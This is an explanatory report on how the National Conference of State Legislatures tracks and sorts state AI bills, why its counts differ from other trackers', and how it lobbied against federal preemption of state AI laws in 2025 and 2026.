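# The National Conference of State Legislatures on AI: Tracking State Laws and Opposing Federal Preemption

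## What NCSL is and how it takes a position on AI

The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) is the bipartisan association of the legislatures of the US states and territories. It was founded in 1975 and has its headquarters in Denver and a second office in Washington, DC. Legislatures join as a whole, so NCSL includes every state legislator and roughly 33,000 legislative staff. NCSL counts and sorts state bills on artificial intelligence (AI), trains the people who write them, and lobbies Congress and the White House to leave states free to regulate AI.

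NCSL's *2025 Annual Report* (2025) describes a mission of serving legislatures and representing the states in Washington. NCSL's staff answered 2,505 research requests in 2025 and maintain bill-tracking databases on more than 40 topics, work that NCSL presents as nonpartisan. In Washington, NCSL argues especially against unfunded mandates and what it calls "unwarranted federal preemption".

NCSL can both track state laws and lobby because its lobbying is mostly about who decides, and seldom about what a state should decide. *AI Takes Center Stage at State Legislative Gatherings*, by the government-relations firm MultiState, explains that NCSL's policies express the states' preferences on federal policy and are not bills for lawmakers to introduce in their own states. But NCSL has at times urged state legislatures to act when they faced a crisis or a serious threat of preemption, according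 to a passage on video franchising in its *Policy Directives and Resolutions* (2024). NCSL's dual role also matters to anyone who uses its counts of state AI laws, because it is a party to the dispute over those laws.

Preemption means federal law displacing state law on the same matter. The US Constitution makes federal law supreme, so Congress can, within its powers, bar states from legislating on a subject or override laws they have already passed. It can also leave states room to legislate. A federal floor is a national minimum standard that states may exceed, while a ceiling is a standard they may not exceed. A savings clause in a federal law keeps specified state laws in force. For example, Congress could set a single rule for AI developers but preserve state laws on fraud. NCSL does not object to all preemption. A banking directive in its *Consent Calendar* (2025) acknowledges the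 benefit of a uniform national credit reporting system and accepts preemption there "in limited areas".

### Who runs it and who pays

An Executive Committee governs NCSL. It has 63 members, according to InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles advocacy groups. Recent presidents have alternated between the parties. Marcus Evans, an Illinois Democrat, succeeded Wayne Harper, a Utah Republican, as president in summer 2025, with Barry Usher, a Montana Republican, as president-elect and Bob Duff, a Connecticut Democrat, as vice president. Legislative staff have their own chair.

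Legislatures pay NCSL annual dues that depend partly on the size of the state. According to InfluenceWatch, NCSL asked Maine for $145,000 in 2023, and New York's budget for fiscal 2025 set aside $454,000. The same profile says that NCSL does not publish its funding sources, but this seems to conflict with NCSL's audited *Financial Report* (2024), which includes a four-page schedule of appropriations by entity.

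NCSL receives private money through the NCSL Foundation for State Legislatures, created in 1982. According to the annual report, the Foundation has 307 sponsors, which are corporations, unions and nonprofit organizations. There are 43 in the $50,000-and-up tier, 68 in the $30,000 tier, 109 in the $15,000 tier and 87 in the $10,000 tier. In fiscal 2025 the Foundation provided $3.4 million for leadership development, staff training, technical assistance and similar programs. Sponsors also attend NCSL's annual meeting, the Legislative Summit. The 2025 Summit in Boston drew 9,111 people, including 1,599 legislators, 1,656 legislative staff and about 950 Foundation sponsors.

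### From a draft to a lobbying position

NCSL's lobbyists work from two kinds of formal statements. A policy directive states a general position on a subject. A resolution is narrower and usually supports a position on a particular federal bill, regulation or action. Any legislator may file either one, or an amendment to an existing text, under the rules of procedure that NCSL (2026) put before its members for revision.

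Once a policy is drafted, it goes through three phases, according to an NCSL training video. In early summer, during Policy Review Week, each standing committee discusses the drafts it will take up. The committee debates, amends and votes on them at the Summit. The full membership then votes at the annual business meeting that closes the Summit. General AI policy goes through the Technology and Communications Committee, one of 11 standing committees, whose members are legislators and legislative staff.

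In NCSL's committees, each state has one vote, cast by its legislators, and an evenly split delegation is recorded as "present" (NCSL, 2022). An amendment needs a simple majority of the states that answered the latest quorum call. A directive or resolution needs three-fourths of them, and states that pass, abstain or vote present still count toward the total. If 40 states answered the call, 30 must vote yes, and an abstention has the same effect as a no. A little over a quarter of those states can therefore block any position, so one that appeals to only one party's delegations is unlikely to pass. The rule also encourages drafters to look for positions that legislators of both parties share, most obviously support for the authority of their own institutions.

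A text that passes committee unanimously goes on the consent calendar, which the business meeting votes on as a group. If even one committee member votes no, the text goes on the debate calendar, where members consider it separately. Once members adopt a text, NCSL's Washington staff can write letters, brief congressional offices and lobby based on it.

NCSL's rules provide two ways to respond to federal bills between its August Summits. A committee may adopt a policy, but it must present the text as its own and not as that of the whole conference. In an emergency, the Executive Committee can act for the whole conference. Under NCSL's bylaws, a policy has the same force as one adopted at the business meeting if three-fourths of the Executive Committee's legislator members, present and voting, approve it.

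### The AI texts of 2024, 2025 and 2026

NCSL's general AI position began as a resolution that Representative Jason Saine of North Carolina introduced for the August 2024 Louisville Summit. The resolution asked Congress and federal agencies to consult states and leave room for their laws, and warned that preemption could interfere with state efforts. NCSL approved it unanimously.

A year later in Boston, after the first congressional fight over preemption of state AI laws, NCSL's members considered a proposal to turn the resolution into a directive. NCSL's *Policy Directives and Resolutions* (2025) lists three other AI items on the agenda, covering financial services, health care and liability insurance. The general AI text and the financial services item reached the consent calendar. The other two went to the debate calendar, which means each had drawn at least one no vote. State legislators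 evidently agreed more on keeping their authority over AI than on some of the ways they might use it.

The members then almost certainly adopted the general directive, though this has to be inferred. MultiState gave August 6 as the date of the final vote. NCSL's annual report lists AI in financial services, an item from the same consent calendar, among the policies that the Summit adopted. In 2026 the chairs of the Technology and Communications Committee, Cindy Ryu of Washington and Paul Cutler of Utah, introduced what NCSL's *Policy Directives and Resolutions* (2026) labels an "amended directive" on AI, which suggests that the 2025 text had taken effect as a directive.

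The committee edited the 2026 draft in Chicago before passing it. The version in NCSL's *Consent Calendar* (2026) adds electoral deepfakes to the abuses that Congress should help states prevent. It also adds employment to the government uses of AI that call for human oversight, and extends a proposed incident database to civil rights issues. The committee did not change the core of the text, which strongly opposes any federal attempt to preempt state AI laws.

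The calendar labels this version a "consent resolution", apparently by mistake, since the committee had received a directive and the text still reads as one. NCSL resolutions are written as a series of "whereas" and "resolved" clauses, and the AI text has neither. Its place on the consent calendar shows that the committee vote was unanimous, and NCSL's *Debate Calendar* (2026) lists no technology items. NCSL's members were due to vote on July 29, 2026. Adoption is very likely because the text met no opposition in committee, but the calendar was printed before the vote and cannot confirm it.

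### The Task Force

Formal positions pass through the standing committee, but a smaller group, the Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, Cybersecurity and Privacy (the Task Force), does much of the study behind them. It began as the Executive Task Force on Cybersecurity, which NCSL created in May 2016 to help legislators protect state computer networks. NCSL's *Cybersecurity Task Force Minneapolis MN Executive Committee Meeting* (2016) summarizes the first session, on May 21, which covered the readiness of state systems, the shortage of skilled staff and the FBI's dispute with Apple over encryption.

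NCSL took up AI gradually. NCSL (2019) reported that its summer meeting in Nashville included an introduction to AI, and NCSL (2020) announced a Privacy Working Group to examine consumer data and government use of data. In June 2023, the group opened its program with a session by the computer scientist Sorelle Friedler on the anatomy of an AI system. The group took its present name between August 10, 2023, when a press release still used the old one, and its meeting on September 28.

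Its leadership was unusually steady. Jacqui Irwin, a Democrat in the California Assembly, was already co-chair in August 2016 (NCSL, 2016). Thomas Alexander, a South Carolina Republican who later became president of his state's Senate, had joined her by December 2017 (NCSL, *Agenda*, 2017). The two were still presiding in February 2025 at a meeting in Tampa, where two other legislators prominent in state AI policy moderated sessions: James Maroney, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, and Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican representative from Texas.

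NCSL discloses who helps pay for this work. The Tampa agenda from NCSL (2025) credits the NCSL Foundation with making the meeting possible. NCSL's *Agenda* (2023) for the June 2023 meeting in Providence lists 18 sponsors of the group, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. NCSL's *Agenda* (2023) for the September meeting in Washington lists the same 18 and six more, including Alibaba, Deloitte and Palo Alto Networks.

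Some sponsors also spoke. In September 2023, Microsoft, Google and BSA, a software industry association, each had a session to present its approach to AI, and the Tampa program gave similar slots to Adobe and OpenAI. Neither 2023 agenda lists what a sponsor pays or links speaking slots to sponsorship. The programs also included state privacy officers, academics and the FBI. *NCSL's AI Task Force Expands Its Reach and Scope* (Tabin, 2024) reports that the Task Force's August 2024 meeting in Louisville drew more than 100 people and included a panel on AI in finance with the American Bankers Association and the Consumer Federation of America. Companies have regular access to the legislators who specialize in AI, but they have no vote on NCSL policy.

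### Teaching legislators about AI

NCSL released its first substantial guide to AI, *Approaches to Regulating Artificial Intelligence: A Primer* (NCSL, 2023), on August 10, 2023. Three staff members, Erlinda Doherty, Susan Frederick and Heather Morton, wrote it with input from a bipartisan work group of 34 legislators and five legislative staff. The primer offers proposed language for a definition of AI, which matters to people drafting statutes because the definition determines which systems a law covers. It also summarizes state and federal activity, describes frameworks that companies use to govern AI, and discusses benefits and risks in fields such as hiring, criminal justice, transportation and financial services.

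The primer gives cautious advice, encouraging policymakers to work out what role state government should have in regulating AI and how far states and the federal government can collaborate. Whitney Westerfield, a Kentucky Republican on the Task Force, called it a guide for policymakers starting to think about how to address the technology, and added that legislators need a common vocabulary and a grasp of the rewards and risks.

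Most of the teaching since then has happened in person. NCSL staff brief the Task Force on new bills. NCSL's *State Legislation Update* (2024), a slide deck for the January meeting, covered AI, deepfakes, cybersecurity and children's privacy. Legislators also teach one another. In Louisville, Colorado senator Robert Rodriguez explained how he helped pass a broad AI law in his state. The Chicago Summit of July 2026 had a panel on children and chatbots, and *2026 National Conference of State Legislatures Legislative Summit* (2026), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, lists one of the speakers. Pluribus News' *Lawmakers tout states' agility in responding to AI's effects on labor market* (2026) reports that at another session Maroney and Doug Fiefia, a Republican representative from Utah, argued that states can respond faster than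 the federal government to AI's effects on jobs.

Staff also travel to the capitols. In 2025, NCSL's testimony to legislative committees on all subjects reached 960 legislators and staff. In April 2026, Darcy Cherry of NCSL briefed an Alaska House committee on the rise in state AI activity while lawmakers there considered their own AI task force. This account comes from Citizen Portal's *NCSL expert says states are racing to regulate AI* (2026), a machine-written summary of the hearing.

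### Other groups in the field

Several organizations with similar names do different work. The National Governors Association represents governors, who sign or veto what legislatures pass. The Council of State Governments serves all three branches of state government, and its policies, unlike NCSL's, are meant for use in the states. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) brings lawmakers together with private-sector leaders to write model bills. ALEC (2026) counted 74 model policies approved at that year's annual meeting, and ALEC's *State AI Policy Toolkit* (2026) offers seven model policies on AI that any lawmaker can introduce. The multistate AI policymaker working group associated with Maroney is an informal network in which legislators compare ideas and draft language, partly to keep their states' laws similar.

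Several of these groups share members. NCSL includes whole legislatures, so any state legislator active in ALEC or in Maroney's group also belongs to NCSL. Fiefia, who shared the Chicago panel with Maroney, also co-chairs a task force on state AI policy with six lawmakers from each party. Future Caucus' *Twelve Young Lawmakers Join Forces to Shape State AI Policy* (2025) lists its members. A legislator can therefore find a model bill in one group, refine it with colleagues in another, and rely on NCSL to defend the state's power to pass it.

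## How NCSL counts and sorts state AI bills

NCSL's figures on state AI laws come from its public database. NCSL staff look for AI bills and resolutions in the states and territories, assign topics to each one and record its progress. From 2025 on, the database covers every introduced measure that staff identify, and they update it monthly. For earlier years, NCSL has a combined list for 2019 to 2022, followed by annual summaries.

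Each entry gives a measure's status and a link to its text. Staff also total the entries by year. These totals include resolutions, which often express a legislature's view or set up a study rather than regulate anyone. NCSL uses the phrase "enacted or adopted" because legislatures enact bills and adopt resolutions.

### Topics

NCSL sorts the measures into about 25 topics. Private sector use covers how companies develop or use AI, and government use covers how public agencies buy, run and oversee it. The elections topic covers AI in campaigns and voting, and the deepfake topic covers synthetic images, audio or video that make people appear to say or do things they did not. Responsible use is a looser label for bills that try to keep AI fair and accountable, for example by prohibiting automated systems that discriminate.

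A bill can have several topics, so the topic figures add up to more than the number of bills. NCSL's *AI Legislation Trends Across the States* (2025), a slide deck from that September, shows 475 bills on private sector use, 251 on government use, 195 on criminal use, 165 on education use and 152 on health. Its 17 topics add up to 2,223 entries, roughly twice the number of bills. The ratio was similar for 2023. NCSL's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a presentation to New Mexico legislators, has 222 entries under 13 topics for 2023, when NCSL counted at least 115 bills.

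The topics have changed. The 2023 list had no topics for criminal use, housing or child sexual abuse material, and in 2024 NCSL still kept a separate page for deepfake bills. Some of the growth since 2023 may therefore come from NCSL collecting more kinds of bills. This cannot explain most of the growth, because the 2025 total would still exceed 900 without the criminal use and child sexual abuse entries.

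A category's share of the bills can change greatly depending on whether each bill is limited to one topic. Gluck, Do and Rice (2025) examined the 2025 bills in *The State of State AI*, written for the Future of Privacy Forum, a data policy nonprofit. Their supplement breaks down NCSL's list by category. The shares add up to about 97%, so the researchers seem to have given each bill a single topic. Private sector use makes up 10.5% of their chart, but the same label applies to nearly half of the bills on NCSL's own slide, where topics overlap.

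Colorado General Assembly staff widened the health topic for *State Legislation on AI and Health Introduced Between 2023 and 2025*. They counted every bill on NCSL's lists that had the health use label or the word "health" in its title or summary. They found 15 bills for 2023 and 168 for 2025, compared with 12 and 152 on NCSL's slides. Over the three years, at least 41 states introduced 247 such bills.

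### The yearly totals

NCSL's totals are easiest to judge beside those of MultiState, which runs its own tracker. NCSL's 2023 figures come from slides its staff showed the Task Force in January 2024 and from an NCSL article (2024), which gives the number of states. Its 2025 figures come from an NCSL policy associate's briefing to an Arizona House committee, as reported in Citizen Portal's *NCSL policy associate briefs Arizona committee on surge of state AI laws* (2026), a machine-written summary.

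The New Mexico presentation shows 2024 bills only by topic, with 941 entries. If bills averaged about 1.9 topics each, as in 2023, that would be an estimated 490 bills. NCSL's 2024 list includes 79 enacted measures in the 50 states.

The 2026 figures date from March 20. The Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026) took them from NCSL's tracker. Longterm Wiki also saved a copy of MultiState's tracker page on March 20. MultiState's earlier totals appear in its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* and *2025 State of State AI Policy*.

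| Year | NCSL | MultiState |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | At least 115 introduced; 27 enacted or adopted, in 18 states and Puerto Rico | Fewer than 200 introduced |
| 2024 | About 490 introduced by September (estimate); 79 enacted in the 50 states | 634 introduced; 99 enacted |
| 2025 | Over 1,200 introduced, in all 50 states, Washington, DC, Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands; roughly 45 states enacted or adopted measures | 1,208 introduced; 144 enacted |
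| 2026, to March 20 | Over 800 introduced, in 44 states and Washington, DC; 14 enacted or adopted, in 13 states | 1,561 introduced, in 45 states |

The March figures for 2026 are early. By July 1, states had enacted 109 AI laws and another 28 on data centers, slightly behind the pace of 2025, according to Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026), which draws on a separate count by New York University's Center on Technology Policy.

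MultiState's March total is almost twice NCSL's. Their totals at the end of 2025 were nearly equal, so the two trackers probably define an AI bill in similar ways. The gap more likely comes from bills that carry over from one year to the next. Most states have two-year sessions, so a bill from 2025 can still pass in 2026, and a tracker has to decide whether to count it again. NCSL includes at least some of these bills, since three of the four new laws that the Free State Foundation describes have 2025 session labels. NCSL's monthly updates may also lag during the busiest part of the year.

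Totals for a finished year keep changing too. For 2025, *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here's What States Are Actually Doing* (Jamison and Palacios Figueroa, 2026) reports roughly 100 laws in 38 states. LexisNexis' *Top Issues for State Lawmakers in 2026* cites NCSL for a figure of 40 states, and the Arizona briefing gives roughly 45. These figures probably come from different points in the year, as governors signed more bills and trackers caught up.

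Other trackers apply narrower rules. The Council of State Governments counted only 252 AI measures for 2025, according to Government Technology (2025).

Some differences are probably mistakes. *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026), from IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, attributes to NCSL a count of 86 private sector bills in 2023 and 589 in 2025. NCSL's own slide shows 38 for 2023. IAPP says the 86 bills were in "at least 25 states, Puerto Rico and the District of Columbia". Route Fifty's *Regulate AI?* (2023) used nearly the same words for AI bills on all topics up to that summer, so the 86 may be a mid-2023 total for every topic. If so, the number of private sector bills grew about fifteenfold in two years, rather than the sevenfold that IAPP's figures imply.

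### Working through 2025

Counts of state AI legislation in 2025 can differ and still be correct. Depending on the count, states considered 1,200 or about 1,000 AI bills and passed 136 or 26 AI laws.

The first two counts differ mainly because they were taken at different times. Gluck and colleagues used NCSL's July 2025 list, which had 1,033 bills. By March 2026, the total for 2025 had passed 1,200. MultiState's count also rose, from 1,136 bills late in 2025 to 1,208 in its final review.

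The Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus* cites an earlier MultiState count, in which 136 of those 1,136 bills became law. The final review raised the number to 144. On either count, about 12% of the bills passed.

Only 26 of the 136 laws directly regulated AI companies, according to the same memo. That number probably comes from MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), which sorts the new laws by what they require of developers, who build AI systems, and deployers, who put them to use. One of these laws is California's SB 53, which requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework. The other 110 laws did things like set rules for government agencies, change criminal law or fund programs.

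The Future of Privacy Forum's tracker uses a narrower definition. Gluck and colleagues left out bills that mention AI only in passing, along with bills on criminal law, elections, housing and public education. They kept bills on government use of AI if these were likely to affect private vendors. That left 210 bills in 42 states, of which they counted 20 as enacted. But they used "enacted" for any bill that had passed both chambers, and nine of the 20 were still waiting for a governor's decision in October 2025 and could still be vetoed.

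Gluck and colleagues also checked how many bills on NCSL's much longer list would require anything of industry. They found that 295 (30.1%) would and 685 (69.9%) would not. These counts add up to 980, but the total in the caption is 1,033. The percentages match the smaller total, so the analysis seems to have left out 53 bills, and the tables include no explanation. The gap makes little difference. Between 66% and 71% of all 1,033 bills would have required nothing of AI companies or other businesses, depending on how many of the 53 would.

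Enacted bills also differ politically from introduced bills. Democrats sponsored about 75% of the bills on the Future of Privacy Forum's list, but Republicans sponsored nearly 41% of the ones that became law. Before California's legislature passed a large group of bills late in the session, the Republican share was closer to 75%. Counts of introduced bills therefore reflect Democratic legislators' priorities more than counts of enacted laws do.

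### Deepfakes and elections

Laws on deepfakes in elections have spread quickly. At the end of 2023, NCSL listed six states with such laws: California, Michigan, Minnesota, Texas, Washington and Wisconsin. By March 2026, according to the Arizona briefing, 26 states had laws on AI in political messaging. Most of these laws require a label or a spoken notice. Vermont's S 23, passed in 2026, for example, requires labels on AI videos of political candidates. Texas and Minnesota go further and prohibit some political deepfakes, Texas for 30 days before an election and Minnesota for 90.

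NCSL has also tracked penalties for deepfakes more generally. In January 2024 it listed nine states with criminal penalties and four with civil ones. Minnesota and New York had both, so 11 states had some kind of penalty. At least 27 states passed deepfake legislation during 2024, according to IAPP's *Open letter* (2024), which argues for state action on AI. The first figure counts states with penalties in force and the second counts states that passed legislation in a single year, so the two don't show a trend. The Free State Foundation reports 188 deepfake bills in 38 states for early 2026 but does not attribute the figure to NCSL.

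### Government use and executive orders

Government use was the largest topic in 2023, with 50 bills, and the second largest in 2025. NCSL's September 2025 slides report that over 10 states had told their agencies to inventory the AI systems they use. Some states also require impact assessments, in which an agency checks a system for problems such as bias. The Arizona briefing gave Connecticut, Maryland, Virginia and Idaho as examples. It also mentioned at least six legislatures with their own AI committees or subcommittees. A more recent law, New York's S 8831, stops state and local governments from using AI in ways that displace public employees.

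Governors' executive orders are harder to count from NCSL's work because they do not pass through a legislature and so do not appear in a list of bills. NCSL reports that at least 30 states have issued guidance on how agencies may use AI, but this figure combines executive orders with rulemaking, legislation and agencies' joint work, so it does not show how many governors have acted.

In September 2023, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed one of the better-known orders, Executive Order N-12-23, which directed state agencies to study and test generative AI. NCSL's slides list the state's later trial projects as an example of executive action.

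### How each side uses the totals

Supporters of preemption tend to cite the number of bills introduced. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, cited "1,200" AI bills when he complained that states were going in 50 directions. His number is close to both NCSL's and MultiState's, but the Institute for Family Studies memo that reports his remark does not give his source. The Free State Foundation, a free-market think tank, used NCSL's figure of over 800 bills to argue that a federal framework should replace a growing patchwork of state laws. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), from Engine, a group that represents startups, makes a similar case using a count of more than 1,500 bills.

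This argument does not always require a count. Jones (2026) gives no total in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*, a press release from a technology trade association. Jones reports that nearly every state with a session in 2026 introduced AI legislation, and calls for a consistent national approach.

Opponents of preemption use the same kind of figures to show that states are doing their job. When NCSL (2025) opposed the moratorium that May, its press release cited activity in at least 45 states and Puerto Rico. The Institute for Family Studies instead used the small number of enacted laws to argue that the patchwork is much less of a problem than the White House claims.

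Enacted laws are better evidence of the burden on companies than introduced bills, because a company does not have to comply with a bill that failed. The total of introduced bills can also exaggerate the number of separate proposals. In New York, for example, the same proposal on chatbot liability was introduced as S 5668 in the Senate and A 6767 in the Assembly, so a tracker could count it twice. But a low number of enacted laws does not show that the burden is small, since one broad law in a large state can affect companies across the country.

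A count also gives every law the same weight. Illinois's 2026 law requiring independent audits of some large AI developers adds one to the total, and so does a law that creates a study group. Some AI laws reduce regulation. Utah's SB 226 narrowed the state's disclosure rules, and Montana's SB 212 limits when government may restrict the use or development of AI. In 2025, Colorado enacted a law that delayed its broad AI act until June 30, 2026. Gluck and colleagues excluded laws that only postpone earlier ones, but a tracker that counts every AI measure would include them.

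NCSL's status field also does not show whether a state enforces a law or whether the law works. According to the Arizona briefing, federal courts have blocked some deepfake disclosure laws because the laws treated parody and satire too broadly. NCSL still counts a blocked law as an enactment for the year it passed.

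## NCSL's campaign against federal preemption since 2025

In May 2025, House Republicans put a moratorium on enforcing state AI laws into the budget reconciliation bill, the tax and spending package President Trump called his "big, beautiful bill". NCSL spent the next seven weeks trying to get the moratorium removed.

### The moratorium in the House

The first version of section 43201(c) would have barred states and localities from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models", AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years after the bill became law. Legislatures could still have passed AI laws, but states could not have enforced new or existing ones during that time.

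Tabin (2025), in *Testimony on Behalf of the National Conference of State Legislatures*, explained the exceptions to a Vermont House committee on May 21. States could keep enforcing laws whose "primary purpose and effect" was to make AI easier to deploy, for example by speeding up permits or procurement. They could enforce general laws that treated AI like other technology that does a similar job, and charge reasonable fees that applied equally to comparable systems. They could also enforce laws with criminal penalties, including bans on AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

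NCSL had already objected in a May 13 letter from its chief executive, Tim Storey, to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Storey argued that "legislative flexibility is essential" because AI's effects on privacy, fraud, schools and jobs keep changing. NCSL publicized the letter the next day.

Barrie Tabin, who leads NCSL's technology lobbying, warned the Vermont committee that the ban would block state laws on biased algorithms, deepfakes and scams against older people, and quite possibly laws protecting children on social media. Tabin also listed protections against noise and high energy costs from data centers. The data center example looks weak, since a noise limit that applies to every industrial site would probably count as a general law. But rules written specifically for AI were plainly at risk unless they carried criminal penalties.

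Tabin said that NCSL would also write to the full House that week. On May 22 the House passed the bill 215 to 214. According to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*, it had first reworded the moratorium to cover state laws "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" AI that had "entered into interstate commerce". The revised sentence, which the law firm DLA Piper quotes, kept the ten-year term. The House probably changed the wording to tie the ban more closely to Congress's power over interstate commerce. The change can't have narrowed the ban much, because most commercial AI products are sold across state lines.

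### The Byrd Rule and the broadband money

A reconciliation bill can pass the Senate by a simple majority, without the 60 votes that most bills need to end debate. But under the Byrd Rule, any senator can challenge a provision in the bill that has no effect on the federal budget, or whose budgetary effect is merely incidental to a change in policy. The Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, advises on whether a provision complies.

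Tabin had told the Vermont committee that the moratorium might fail this test because it was mainly a regulatory measure. NCSL went further in a June 5 letter, claiming that the moratorium broke the rule.

The claim was strong against the House text. Inside Global Tech's *Senate Parliamentarian Clears Revised State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Reconciliation Bill* (2025) explains that a blanket ban would likely have violated the rule, and that the Senate version was drafted with this problem in mind. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, changed the ban so that states would have to observe the moratorium to receive federal money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program. BEAD was a $42.45 billion program to expand internet access, and the bill would add another $500 million.

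The parliamentarian cleared Cruz's version in late June, then reopened her review because senators disagreed about how much money was at stake. She finally advised that the moratorium could stay if its conditions applied only to the new $500 million, according to Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025). Cruz declared the issue settled, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*.

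NCSL therefore lost its argument under the Byrd rule, though the rule had still weakened the moratorium. The House bill's ban would have applied to every state, but the version the parliamentarian described would have let a state keep enforcing its AI laws if it gave up its share of a fairly small fund.

The bill's text may not have matched that description. In a legal memo, Arnold and Bullock (2025) concluded that the plain wording would most likely have put all $42.45 billion at risk, and they still saw the problem in the June 30 text. If they were right, a state with strong AI laws could have lost broadband money that Congress had approved years earlier.

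NCSL's next letter, which its officers sent to the Senate's party leaders on June 24, focused on this money. NCSL (2025) announced it in the name of its president, Wayne Harper, and the Executive Committee. Raw Story's *'Reject this': State lawmakers beg Congress to ditch key megabill provision* names two Republican signatories, Harper and Barry Usher, and two Democrats, Brian Patrick Kennedy of Rhode Island and Marcus Evans. They called the provision "a clear overreach that undermines cooperative federalism" and said it put infrastructure investment at risk. They asked senators to work with states on AI instead, "without coercion or federal overreach".

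### The Senate vote

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, played the deciding role in the moratorium's defeat. She had been negotiating with Cruz over a five-year version, but when the talks failed, she joined Republican Susan Collins and Democrats Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey in an amendment to remove the moratorium entirely. The Senate adopted it 99 to 1 early on July 1, as Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025) reports.

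Fewer senators had opposed the moratorium all along than the margin suggests. Days earlier, Axios had calculated that the amendment would need four Republican votes if every Democrat supported it. What moved the first few Republicans therefore matters most, and several groups besides NCSL were lobbying them.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, published a letter from 260 state legislators on June 3. MacKenzie, in *State Lawmakers Urge Congress to Drop AI Law Preemption*, reports that the signers came from all 50 states. They were 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent, according to Pluribus News' *State lawmakers urge Congress to reject AI regulation moratorium*, and the lead authors were Brandon Guffey, a South Carolina Republican, and Liz Larson, a South Dakota Democrat. The legislators signed as individuals, and NCSL did not issue the letter. Forty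 state attorneys general had sent their own letter in May.

Six organizations of state and local officials wrote a joint letter on June 26: the Council of State Governments, the National League of Cities, the US Conference of Mayors, the National Association of Counties, the International City/County Management Association and the National Association of State Chief Information Officers (NASCIO). The letter, published by NASCIO (2025), also opposed tying any federal funds to the moratorium. NCSL did not sign, perhaps because its officers had written two days before. The National Governors Association and ALEC did not sign either.

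Seventeen Republican governors, acting without their association, asked their party's leaders in Congress to remove the provision, according to Route Fifty's *AI moratorium could return despite removal from ‘Big, Beautiful Bill’* (2025). A letter from the American Civil Liberties Union, posted by the Senate Commerce Committee, lists their states, including Blackburn's state, Tennessee. The US Chamber of Commerce, the National Association of Manufacturers, the Consumer Technology Association and conservative groups such as the Club for Growth supported the provision.

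NCSL deserves some credit for the result, but probably only a minor share. The House passed the moratorium nine days after Storey's letter. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), support collapsed within the majority party, and Republican governors and the House Freedom Caucus, a group of conservative members, both opposed the moratorium. These groups had influence over Republican senators that a bipartisan association lacks. In her explanation, Blackburn mentioned her work with state legislators, but also with parents and Tennessee's creative community.

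NCSL's clearest contribution was a bipartisan objection from the state legislatures whose laws were at stake, which opponents in Congress found useful. The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*, evidently written by the committee's Democrats, lists a sentence from the officers' letter first. This is good evidence that senators' staff read the letter, but not that it changed a vote.

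### The defense bill

The White House returned to the idea within weeks, proposing in its July 2025 AI Action Plan to withhold some broadband money from states with burdensome AI laws. In November, Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said Republican leaders were considering adding preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defense policy bill. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, notes that lawmakers often add unrelated measures to this bill because Congress passes it every year. Trump endorsed the plan and called for "one Federal Standard".

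Task Force members visited congressional offices that month to argue against preemption. NCSL also issued a statement opposing the use of executive action or legislation to override state AI laws. MLex's *NCSL says US federal effort to override, restrict state AI regulation wrong* quotes NCSL as saying that "these attempts undermine the democratic process". The summary is undated, but the statement fits late November, when the defense bill and a leaked draft executive order were both under discussion.

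Many of the same groups opposed preemption again. Nearly 300 state legislators signed a new letter, according to Pluribus News' *State legislators say AI preemption would stifle policy innovation*. The National Association of Attorneys General published a letter from 36 attorneys general on November 25 (NAAG, 2025), and NASCIO (2025) wrote the next day. Supporters were now presenting preemption as part of a package on children's online safety, which made it harder to oppose. NASCIO replied that the proposal would take away states' power to protect children.

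Congress left preemption out of the defense bill. NCSL's effect is even harder to isolate here than in the summer. Supporters had not released the proposal's text when the campaign began, and Quinlan quotes a civil rights advocate who had seen little support from Senate Majority Leader John Thune or House Speaker Mike Johnson. Weak support may have contributed to the proposal's failure as much as strong opposition did.

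### The December 2025 order

Trump then acted without Congress. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so the December 2025 order relied on pressure. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* (2025) describes how it was meant to work:

- The attorney general would set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court.
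- The commerce secretary would publish a list of "onerous" state laws within 90 days.
- The commerce secretary would also set conditions on states' access to BEAD money, and other agencies would consider similar conditions on their discretionary grants.
- White House advisers would draft a bill to preempt conflicting state laws.

The funding conditions revived the approach the Senate had rejected in July, except that federal agencies would now apply them. Even without a lawsuit, a legislature might drop a bill to avoid appearing on the list.

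On December 19, NCSL and four other organizations asked Trump to reconsider his executive order. In NASCIO's *Joint Statement on the Presidential Executive Order*, they warned of lost protections, uncertain federal funding and expensive litigation. They proposed an Intergovernmental AI Working Group, where state and local officials would help identify state policies that could inform national ones. They also said they wanted a "strong, unified framework", but they disagreed with the White House about how to reach one and whether state laws would remain in force under it.

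The other signatories were the Council of State Governments, the National League of Cities, the US Conference of Mayors and NASCIO. The counties' association and the city managers did not sign this time, and the National Governors Association and ALEC were again absent.

There is no sign that the White House created the working group. States kept legislating. Six months later, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that they were increasingly doing what Trump had warned them against, although there were slightly fewer new AI laws by July than at the same point in 2025.

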